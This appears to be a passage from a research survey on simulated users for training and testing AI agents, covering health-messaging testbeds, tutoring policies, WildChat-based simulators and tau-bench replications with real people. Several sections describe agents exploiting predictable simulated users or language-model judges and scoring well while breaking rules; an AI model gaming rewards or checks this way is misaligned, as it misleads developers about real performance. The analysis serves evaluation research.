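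Karine and Marlin had used the same setting once in their 2024 paper, which explains why. They wanted to plot 30 full days of two deliberately poor policies, one of which always sent the same message, and a participant who quit would have cut the plot short. The setting is reasonable for that purpose, but in a comparison of agents it removes a penalty that a good agent is supposed to avoid. With a threshold of 1.5, the participant in the table above would still be there on day 8, and a well-chosen message would earn another 133 steps from someone who should already have quit.

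In one scenario of the 2025 experiments, the agent with the language model earned a median of 920 steps per study, and the agent without it earned 623. Both figures may include days on which the participant would have left under the default threshold of 0.99. The ranking is probably still right, because *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) describes similar experiments with dropout enabled, in which the agent with the language model also did better when participants were often unable to walk.

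The results of those experiments depended heavily on one assumed number: how much the risk of quitting rose with each message sent on a day when the participant couldn't walk, which was about a quarter of days. When the increase was 0.05, every participant completed the 50 days with either agent. When it was 0.4, every participant whose agent lacked the language model quit early. There were only five runs per setting, and the 2025 appendix used different rates, so the result can't be assumed to hold there. Still, it suggests that leaving dropout out of the simulation can hide much of the language model's contribution.

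The experiments also produced two odd results with the same cause. The agent with the language model achieved more total steps when participants were more often unable to walk, even though they took no steps on those days. The underlying agent was sending too many messages, so almost any pause helped, and the language model cancelled messages on those days, which gave habituation time to fall. The model that read participants' notes most accurately (99.9% correct) did not achieve the most steps. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions* suggests that the less accurate models sometimes withheld a message by mistake, and the participant benefited from the rest.

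### Simulated users from an earlier study

The step-count simulator's designers chose its rates themselves. A team from Harvard and the universities of Michigan and Wisconsin instead based its simulated users on records of real people, to prepare for a clinical trial called MiWaves. The trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants and was aimed at people aged 18 to 25 who regularly used cannabis. Twice a day for 30 days, an agent decided whether to send each participant a message. Its reward was an engagement score, from 0 for somebody who neither opened the app nor completed a check-in to 3 for somebody who completed the check-in and reported thinking about or using the app's suggestions. The team assumed that people who engaged more would use less cannabis.

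In *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe building the testbed with data from SARA, a 30-day study in which 70 people of the same age group had a 50% chance each day of receiving a message encouraging them to fill in a survey. The data didn't fully match what the testbed needed, so the team filled the gaps with assumptions. They split each day's reported cannabis use into a morning and an evening part, then raised both by half because they expected heavier users. SARA had no equivalent of the top engagement score, so they randomly changed half of the 2s to 3s.

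The team also excluded the 28 of 70 participants whose cannabis use was unknown or uncertain on more than 20 days. It coded days as unknown when a participant had not answered the weekly survey, and 1,147 of the 2,100 daily entries in the original data were unknown. The excluded people were thus largely those who had stopped answering. Missing answers are some of the best evidence of fatigue in such a study, though they also make models harder to fit. The team based its simulated participants on the remaining 42 people, who had tired of the surveys less.

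For each of the 42 people, the team fitted a model that predicts the engagement score from that person's recorded behaviour at that point in the study and whether the agent has just sent a message. The model does not use earlier messages, so the simulation is missing feedback from past messages. An agent could send a message at every opportunity for a month without changing how the simulated person responds to the next one.

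Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) assumed that simulated users tire of messages in *reBandit*, a paper about the algorithm they were developing for MiWaves. They defined a dose as a weighted average of the messages sent at the previous six decision points. The most recent message has a weight of 0.25 and the oldest 0.10, and a user who received all six has a dose of 1. A higher dose makes low engagement more likely. The researchers set the size of this effect without using data on fatigue, so it doesn't show how quickly real people tire. They added up the weights that each person's model gave to the other inputs, such as app use and the day of the week, and used either the whole sum (high habituation) or a sixth of it (low). This kept the simulated users different from each other.

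They then ran 500 simulated trials, each with 120 users, in 15 versions of the testbed. The versions differed in how well messages worked, how strong habituation was and whether half or all of the users were susceptible to it. They compared three policies. reBandit learns a separate model for each user but also uses information from other users. A pooled method learns one model for everybody, and the third policy sends messages at random half the time. The table gives the average total engagement per user, out of a possible 180, in the versions with the weak message effect found in SARA.

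| Habituation in the testbed | reBandit | Pooled method | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.5 | 127.8 | 127.8 |
| Low, all users | 126.0 | 125.8 | 125.2 |
| High, half of users | 123.2 | 123.2 | 119.0 |
| High, all users | 119.6 | 119.6 | 110.3 |

Without habituation, reBandit beat random messages by less than one point, so there was little reason to use a learning algorithm. With high habituation in all users, it won by more than nine points, but its advantage over the pooled method disappeared. A developer using the testbed to decide whether to personalise messages would therefore get a different answer depending on a reaction that the researchers had made up.

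Ghosh and colleagues explain that adding habituation in the same way to every simulated user made them more alike, which left less for a personalised method to learn. They point out that real habituation may instead increase the differences between people.

Both learning methods in that comparison treat each decision as if it affected only the immediate response, because the researchers judged the data too scarce and noisy for a method that plans ahead. To discourage excessive messaging, they subtracted a fixed penalty for each message from the reward the algorithm learned from. The penalty is the same whether a person last heard from the app this morning or a week ago, so it only crudely approximates fatigue.

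The published design for the trial handled fatigue differently. Ghosh and colleagues compared 24 variants of the algorithm in nine versions of the testbed, none of which included a reaction to the number of messages. In four of them, the benefit of a message shrank steadily to zero by day 30 whatever the agent did, so the agent gained nothing by holding messages back. According to its equations, the final algorithm also learns from the plain reward, without the deduction for each message.

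The simplest model of how messages work consistently scored best in the testbed, but the researchers recognised that this was because they had built the simulated users to respond as that model assumes. They chose a fuller model for the trial because it scored only slightly worse and could pick up effects in real participants that the testbed lacked.

### Guessing a rate before anyone can measure it

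Before a trial, a team needs fatigue rates to test its agent, but the data that would reveal those rates come from sending people messages in the trial. Older data may not help. SARA participants never received more than one message a day, while MiWaves could send two, so any estimate for the higher dose would have to extrapolate. Even the effect of a single message was unclear in the SARA data, since none of the four terms for it differed clearly from zero in the team's regression on 1,210 observations. The delayed effect of several messages would be even harder to detect.

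Without measurements, designers can easily choose very different values. By default, a wrongly tailored message in the step-count simulator raises the risk of quitting by 0.4, so a participant who starts at zero leaves after three such messages in a row. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* uses 0.05 for a participant who is able to walk, so quitting takes 20 such messages. Karine and Marlin vary the rates between simulated people, but by at most 25% either side of the default in their main experiment. That makes an agent robust to ordinary differences between people if the default is about right, but not if it is eight times too high.

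The designers also have to guess what form fatigue takes. In the step-count simulator, habituation takes about a week without messages to fall by half. In reBandit's testbed, the dose returns to zero after six decision points without a message, which is three days. An agent trained in that testbed would learn that three days of silence removes all fatigue, however many messages it sent before. Fatigue also has different effects in the two simulators. Habituated walkers respond less to each message, while habituated users in reBandit's testbed engage less with the app even when the agent sends nothing. Zhao recommends testing such agents under habituation and missing responses, but varying the rates, as in domain randomisation, covers only the form of fatigue that the simulator already models.

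Data from one trial can narrow the guesses used to simulate patients for the next. The MiWaves agent always chose partly at random, so some participants received more messages than others in similar circumstances, and comparing them can show the effect of the extra messages. The trial offered up to 7,320 such choices, 60 for each of 122 people. The reward complicates the comparison, because a participant who has given up on the app and one who is merely busy both score 0. The trial also lasted only a month, which is short for reactions like those that Google followed for about three months at a time.

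The same element of chance limited how much harm a wrong guess could do. The probability of sending a message always stayed between 20% and 80%, so even an agent that always favoured sending would send only about 48 of the 60 possible messages. Ghosh and colleagues set both limits so that they could analyse the data properly afterwards. The drawback of the lower limit is that a participant who is tired of the app still gets a message at about one opportunity in five.

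## Agents trained on simulated people and then tried on real ones

The health-app teams could test how their agents coped with the fatigue the teams had assumed, but they couldn't test whether training in the simulator would help real people. That requires training an agent on simulated people, then having real people compare it with an agent trained differently or not at all. Such experiments are expensive. An early one was in tutoring, and the most thorough recent one tested a chat assistant.

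### A teaching policy that won only in simulation

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, worked with a tutoring program for fractions in which a policy chooses each student's next exercise. To compare policies without a classroom trial, they used a student model, which predicts how a student will answer and how much the student learns from each exercise. The simulation predicted that a new policy would beat the existing one, but real students did no better with it.

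One likely cause is that the same student model was used both to find the policy and to evaluate it. A model fitted to past lessons has to extrapolate to exercise orders nobody has tried. The search favours policies whose results the model overestimates, and evaluating the chosen policy in the same model repeats the error.

The researchers' remedy is to score every policy under several student models and put the results in a matrix. The scores below are invented test results out of 100, and policy A was chosen using model 1.

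| Student model used as the simulator | Existing policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 62 | 61 | 69 |
| Model 3 | 58 | 55 | 66 |

A developer who saw only the first row would pick policy A and expect a gain of 20 points. The other two rows suggest that this gain depends on something specific to model 1. Policy B has a smaller predicted gain but beats the existing policy under all three models, so it is the better candidate for a classroom trial.

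The matrix can expose errors that differ between models, but not a reaction that all of them leave out, such as boredom. A test with a second language model has the same limitation.

### One assistant and four kinds of simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment that varied only the simulated user. The assistant's starting model (Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model), the learning method, the reward and the scoring instructions stayed the same.

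The tasks came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chat assistants. The main version covers April 2023 to May 2024, when the assistants were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers removed duplicates, formulaic requests and conversations in other languages, which left about 269,000 conversations for training. A language model summarised what each person had wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The simulated user saw this summary, but the assistant had to work out the goal from the conversation.

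Each training step used 64 tasks, and the assistant had five separate conversations about each one. A conversation stopped when the simulated user ended it or after five user messages, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two other language models then read the conversation and the summary of the user's goal, and each gave the assistant a score from 0 to 10 for addressing the goal, being useful and being clear. The reward was the average of the two scores. The learning method compared the five conversations about each task and made the replies in the better ones more likely. A run took about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

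Three of the four simulated users were role-playing simulators:

- **The basic role-player** wrote every message itself. Its instructions told a general language model to act as a human user, start with vague demands, make occasional mistakes and avoid effort.
- **The role-player with real openings** began with the message that the person in WildChat had actually sent, and made up the rest.
- **The role-player with personas** also used real openings, but its instructions varied at random between tasks. Some users asked side questions, some typed carelessly, and some were in a hurry and complained with phrases such as "too long" or "just answer".

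The fourth user was a fitted simulator. Suh and colleagues took the language model that played the other three and trained it further to predict what people in WildChat wrote next. This simulator also began each conversation with a real opening.

### What 283 people preferred

The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, with two anonymous assistants answering side by side. At each turn, the participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices in total.

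The assistant trained on the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, counting a tie as half a win. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so people showed no clear preference for either. The assistant trained on the fitted simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained on the role-player (53.4% to 61.1%).

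On this evidence, training on the role-player neither helped the assistant with real people nor measurably harmed it. The training had appeared to succeed, because the judges' average score with the role-player as the user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Training on the fitted simulator did help with real people, but only modestly, since the untrained assistant still won about four in ten comparisons.

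Participants' comments suggest some of what the scores did not capture. They often liked the thoroughness and clean structure of the assistant trained on the role-player, but also found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. They described the one trained on the fitted simulator as more personal and more aware of the context, though some found it too long or too literary. The untrained assistant won some comparisons because it was brief.

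### Openings, personas and size

The people in this study tried only two of the trained assistants, and those two had practised on simulated users that differed in both their opening messages and their reactions. The fitted simulator began with real messages, while the basic role-player invented its own. The other two role-players separate these effects, but only in an automated test.

That test, WildBench, contains 1,024 real conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three new language-model judges then decide by majority vote which items on a checklist the reply satisfies. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply satisfies more items than the other assistant's.

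| How the assistant was trained | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fitted simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

The assistant trained with the fitted simulator satisfied 7.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the one trained with the basic role-player. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points, so part of people's preference may have come from how the practice conversations began rather than how the simulated users reacted later.

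Personas added another 1.1 points. The assistant trained with them had a 51.0% win rate against the one trained on real openings alone, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so the improvement could be chance. The personas also mixed impatience with side questions and typing errors, so we can't isolate the effect of impatience from this result. Telling the simulated user to be impatient made it complain about long answers, but didn't give it whatever else the fitted simulator had learned from real people.

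A larger or newer language model did not help the role-player either. With personas, the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one was 61.3% when the original 14-billion-parameter model played the user, 60.0% with a newer model of the same size, and 63.3% with a newer 32-billion-parameter model. None of these differences was statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like the people it represents. Size did help the fitted simulator, where the win rate was 67.9% with 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion, and 75.0% with 32 billion.

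The size of the difference also depended on the kind of task. The assistant trained on the fitted simulator beat the one trained on the basic role-player by the most in creative writing (12.9 points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding, where tasks tend to have a correct answer and so depend more on whether the assistant can solve the problem than on how it deals with the user.

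The assistant in the last row of the table complicates the case for simulation. The researchers had it write the next reply at each point in recorded conversations and rewarded each reply separately, so it never saw how anyone responded to what it wrote. Yet it did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained on the fitted simulator, winning 49.3% of their direct comparisons.

This method has an advantage on WildBench because the method and the benchmark both involve writing one reply to a recorded conversation. When the two assistants talked with simulated users over several turns, the one trained on the fitted simulator scored higher with all five simulators, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The two assistants were not compared by real people. Much of the fitted simulator's benefit on WildBench may therefore come from exposing the assistant to real people's messages, which doesn't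 require simulating their reactions.

### Testing an assistant with a different simulator

For those multi-turn tests, Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator, including ones it had not trained on. This resembles the tutoring matrix, with assistants in place of teaching policies. They also built a second fitted simulator from later WildChat conversations that did not overlap with the first set, and used it only for testing. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

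| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on basic role-player | Trained on role-player with personas | Trained on fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because any assistant scores higher with cooperative users. In the first row, the assistant trained on the basic role-player and the one trained on the fitted simulator are only 0.2 points apart. A developer who tested them on the role-player would have had no reason to prefer either, though people preferred the one trained on the fitted simulator. When tested on the fitted simulator, the two are 9.6 points apart.

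The difference also grows during a conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained on the fitted simulator with the one trained on real openings followed by role-play. When the fitted simulator played the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the score of the one trained with role-play fell faster. When the role-player played the user, the scores stayed about the same, because its later messages were no harder to answer than its earlier ones. A test of one or two turns would have missed most of this difference.

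The researchers suggest using cross-simulator tests as a practical substitute for a trial with people. Their results support this for choosing between trained assistants, since the same one did better with the fitted simulators and with the human participants. The tests were much less reliable for judging whether training had helped at all. With the fitted simulator as the user, the assistant trained on the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people had no preference between them.

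Several things could explain this. The judges may give more weight to thoroughness than people do, and the human study covered only writing tasks. The judges also scored whole conversations, while people compared one pair of replies at a time. Whatever the reason, an improvement with an unfamiliar simulator is weak evidence of an improvement for people.

### How an agent exploits a predictable user

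Suh and colleagues attribute the role-players' failure to their predictability. In Markov decision process terms, a role-player is a nearly deterministic transition rule, meaning that a given reply from the assistant almost always leads to the same kind of next message. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Training with role-players keeps returning to the same few kinds of conversation, so the assistant becomes good at those and learns little about the rest.

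For example, if a simulated user always accepts a first draft and then asks for one small addition, an assistant can earn high scores by writing a long draft immediately, without asking who will read it. This habit causes no problems until a user says that the whole approach is wrong. The assistant hasn't learned to recover from that because it never happened in training.

As Suh and colleagues recount, Carroll and colleagues had studied the same problem in a simpler setting, Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Agents that practise only with one another can settle on private conventions that fail with a human partner. An agent trained with a model that imitated recorded human play could coordinate with real people.

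An agent can also exploit language-model judges by learning to write whatever they score highly, which is one reason the Berkeley researchers used different judges for WildBench. *LOGIGEN* removes the judges. It turns business rules into database constraints that reject forbidden actions, and generates 20,000 practice tasks in eight domains. The reward depends on whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent gets nothing for a convincing conversation if the booking is wrong.

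This approach raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark described earlier, from 40.7% to 79.5%. But checking the outcome objectively doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a predictable simulated customer, as the earlier comparison of simulator temperatures showed. If the customer always volunteers a booking number at the same point, the agent can reach the correct database state without learning to ask for one.

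Agents can exploit fitted simulators too. The one fitted to WildChat learned how people reacted to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As a new assistant changes during training, its replies become unlike any in those records, so the simulator must extrapolate how people would react. The simulator sometimes repeated the user's previous message, and the researchers had to make it generate another. They suggest either starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new conversations with the improved assistant and refitting the simulator. The second option requires some of the human effort that simulation was meant to save.

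A fitted simulator is also harder to adapt to another job than a role-player, whose instructions developers can rewrite. Suh and colleagues expect theirs to struggle as a customer in τ-bench, where the simulated user must follow instructions thousands of tokens long. Their simulator learned from general chat, with only a short statement of the user's goal.

### Users who could leave and almost never did

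The role-players had instructions to send a closing signal once they had what they wanted or decided that the assistant couldn't help. To see whether they did so at realistic moments, the researchers replayed recorded conversations and asked each simulator, at every user turn, to continue or stop. The role-players almost never stopped, even where the real person had. The fitted simulator, which had learned from a marker added to the end of each conversation, recognised most of the endings.

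Telling the role-players in writing that they could leave was therefore not enough to make them do so. Simulators that were better at ending conversations tended to produce better assistants, but their messages were also closer to people's in length and meaning, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

The reward is another reason for caution. The judges scored how helpful the assistant had been in the conversation that took place, so if the user left after two messages, the assistant did not lose the benefits of three more. In the invented messaging example, the agent lost every later day's benefit when a user left. An assistant trained on the fitted simulator could therefore have little incentive to keep users, even though some of them left.

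The human study couldn't measure departures either, because participants received $10 for completing it and risked losing the payment if they withdrew early. The study took about 40 minutes, and they had to continue for at least five turns, even with two assistants they disliked. At home, people might have stopped using one assistant sooner than another.

The study by Suh and colleagues is good evidence that training agents on unrealistic simulated users can fail to benefit real people, but it does not isolate the effect of fatigue or dropout. To test dropout, researchers would need two simulators that differed only in whether users could leave, a reward that accounted for users leaving, and human participants who were free to quit.

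### Adding difficult behaviour on purpose

*MIMESIS*, the fitted simulator that researchers at Meta and two universities described in October 2026, deliberately adds some of these reactions. Its developers used a language model to label difficult user behaviour in 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported their thoughts, then grouped the labels into 13 types. The most common was judging an answer by a standard that the user had never mentioned. Two others resemble the reactions missing from many simulators: pressing the agent impatiently while giving it little to work with, and abandoning a thread before reaching its goal.

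The simulator then practised these behaviours in customer-support conversations of up to eight user turns. One third of the scenarios called for no special behaviour, and each of the others for one of the 13 types. The reward depended 40% on whether the behaviour appeared, 30% on whether it came at a suitable moment, and the rest on naturalness and consistency with the facts of the case. If the simulator announced the behaviour instead of acting it out, it lost half the reward.

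This teaches a simulated user to abandon a conversation at a plausible point, but the assigned scenario determines whether the user should leave, so the user doesn't directly learn to abandon bad agents more often than good ones. An agent can learn to keep people in a conversation only if its actions change their chance of leaving.

The added behaviour can also go too far. In one example, a privacy-conscious customer wants to exchange a desk lamp. The real person asked why the shop needed a name and postcode, and then gave them. Two leading general models, playing the customer, gave identifying details without hesitation. The larger version of *MIMESIS* refused repeatedly and then asked for a transfer, while the smaller version hesitated and then cooperated, much as the real customer had. A single example can't show how often this happens, but an agent that practised mainly on simulated customers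 like the larger version might learn to give up on people who only want to know why their details are needed.

To test *MIMESIS* as a training environment, its developers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter agent by the same method, one with the larger version of *MIMESIS* simulating the user and the other with GPT-5.5. They tested both copies on eight kinds of task, including three that were absent from training, with nine simulated users that neither copy had encountered in training. The copy trained with *MIMESIS* scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for the other, and did better overall with each of the nine users.

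Another version of the method raised the average to 31.1 by adding written coaching. After a conversation, a coaching model read the simulated user's next message and private thoughts about the agent's reply, then wrote a note on how the agent could have served the user better. Training favoured the parts of the original reply that fitted this advice. The simulator generates the private thoughts, so the quality of the advice is limited by how accurately they reflect what real people think.

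Real people supplied the conversations used to build the simulator and the records used to check its realism, but the trained agents were compared only on how they did with simulated users. The results show that the training carries over to unfamiliar simulators, but it may not carry over to people. In the Berkeley experiment, the assistant trained on the basic role-player also improved with unfamiliar simulators but gained nothing with people.

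The improvement was uneven even among simulated users. On the customer-service tasks, the agent trained on *MIMESIS* without coaching scored higher with five of the nine users than the agent trained on GPT-5.5 did, the same with two and lower with two.

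## Customer-service and medical-advice tests repeated with real people

Developers usually test finished agents on simulated people too, so a reaction missing from training may also be missing from the test. Researchers can find out how much this matters by repeating a test with real people and keeping everything else the same. Two teams did this with *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, and a third ran a similar comparison for medical advice.

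### A τ-bench task from start to finish

Each task in *τ-bench* gives the customer a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

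A language model receives this instruction and writes Mei's messages. The agent has a written policy and 15 software tools, most of which read or change the shop's database. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei can't do both. The agent has to look up the order, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures, and book the return after she confirms.

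At the end, a program checks the database and looks for both figures in the agent's messages. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 after breaking a rule, for example by booking the return without asking Mei to confirm it.

This kind of scoring works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until they could find no ambiguity. Mei therefore can't do many things ordinary customers do, such as change her mind, accept a voucher or decide that $54 isn't worth the effort. She is meant to send the stop signal once the agent has done what she asked. She could send it earlier, but her instruction gives her no reason to. Without the signal, the conversation runs until the agent reaches its limit of 30 actions. An agent can therefore ask for the same order number four times and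 still score 1.

Later benchmarks have kept this design. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), *τ²-bench* adds technical-support tasks in which both the agent and the customer can use tools. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service and runs without human participants. Its simulated customer also works from predefined goals.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Xuhui Zhou, Weiwei Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University describe the larger of the two human studies. They recruited 451 people through Prolific to play the customers in all 165 *τ-bench* tasks, three per task. Each participant read the customer's instruction, typed the customer's messages, and then filled in a survey about the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

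The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Picking the highest of many results exaggerates the difference somewhat. But the tasks, the agent and the scoring program were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how the customers behaved.

GPT-4o, one of the 31 models, wrote very differently from the people it stood in for:

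| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences. The participant needed eight messages to finish and GPT-4o three. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime.

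Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much each of these habits helps the agent. Politeness alone probably helps very little. Supplying complete information early should help more, because the agent then has less to ask for and fewer chances to misunderstand.

### Scoring the simulators

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

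USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)] / 6.

The four *D* terms compare the customers' behaviour. D₁ covers style, D₂ how much information they give and how early, D₃ how they ask for and express clarity, and D₄ the signs of frustration and changes of approach that tend to follow mistakes. Each term averages several measurements like those in the table above. If a measurement is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

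100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7, for its short messages and about 48 for its polite messages. A simulator that matched the human average exactly would score 100.

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the difference across levels, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. MAE, the mean absolute error, measures how far the simulator's survey answers are from people's answers about the same conversations.

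| | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (D₁) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information (D₂) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification (D₃) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors (D₄) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Calibration, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Survey answers, 100 × (1 − MAE) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
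| **USI** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models, but well below the 92.7 that one group of participants scored when compared with the others. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the newest models in the study, scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Stronger models tended to score higher only among OpenAI's models. This fits the Berkeley result that a larger language model was no better as a role-player for training.

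The index helps identify simulators that talk unlike people, but it is poor at detecting missing feedback. D₄ counts words such as "frustrated" or "useless" in all of the customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A simulated customer who complained at random could therefore score as well as one who complained about bad service, although only the second would give the agent useful feedback. None of the six measures records when a customer gives up, so a simulator that never left early could still have a very high index if its wording, survey answers and success rates were close to people's.

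UserLM-8B is one of four specialised models in the study, trained to simulate users or to behave more like people. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with real people, so these simulated customers made the test too hard. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of complicated role-playing instructions rather than to greater realism. For instance, UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. The explanation is plausible, since the four models also scored poorly on the index and Suh and colleagues had expected their own fitted simulator to struggle with *τ-bench* for the same reason, but no experiment tested it directly. A specialised model that could follow the instructions might do much better.

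### Telling the simulator to be difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the simulator's faults with a new prompt, which told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 of the tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
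| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the customer less polite and a little slower to disclose everything. It also doubled how often the customer expressed uncertainty, which had been about right before, and the customer showed less emotion despite being told to be frustrated. Calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers call this a small initial experiment, and one bad prompt doesn't rule out a good one. But the result resembles that of Suh and colleagues, who told their role-players to leave when dissatisfied and found that they almost never did.

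### A high score and an unhappy customer

Participants' survey answers also often differed from the automatic score. The person playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that *τ-bench* scored as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as successes.

Some of this disagreement can be explained without assuming that the program was wrong. The program can check whether the right record changed better than a customer can, since the customer can't see the database and may be satisfied even if the refund went to the wrong card. An agent may also be right to refuse a request that the policy forbids. When participants said that a policy had prevented the agent from helping and that the agent had explained this clearly, the program scored 81% of the conversations as successes.

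The *τ-bench* score is a much worse predictor of whether the customer would come back. The survey asked participants how efficient and smooth the conversation had been and whether they would use the agent again for a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues found almost the same distribution of answers for conversations that scored 0 and those that scored 1. A developer comparing two agents by their *τ-bench* scores would therefore learn almost nothing about which one customers would rather use.

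Developers also can't safely replace people's survey answers with a language model's. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It slightly underrated the agent on whether it had completed the task. Its ratings were therefore most inflated for the customer's experience, which the automatic score doesn't help developers assess.

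### Which customers a simulator stands in for

Real customers also differ from one another. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) repeated only the shop tasks from *τ-bench* with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers first changed the model that played the customer. Over all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This range of nearly nine points could reverse the ranking of two agents tested with different simulated customers. Newer models may have seen the benchmark during training, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from that.

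The human study used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs of each task, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. The agent's average success rate was 50% in these simulated runs and 45.2% with American participants, but the gaps were larger at some difficulty levels and went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people in 30.8% of attempts. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

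Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs are a small sample. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, and would then look easier in later runs. This effect is the same for every group of participants, so it can't explain the differences between groups. The table shows these differences for participants aged 18 to 34. The calibration error is the average difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success with people and with the simulated customer at each level of difficulty.

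| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

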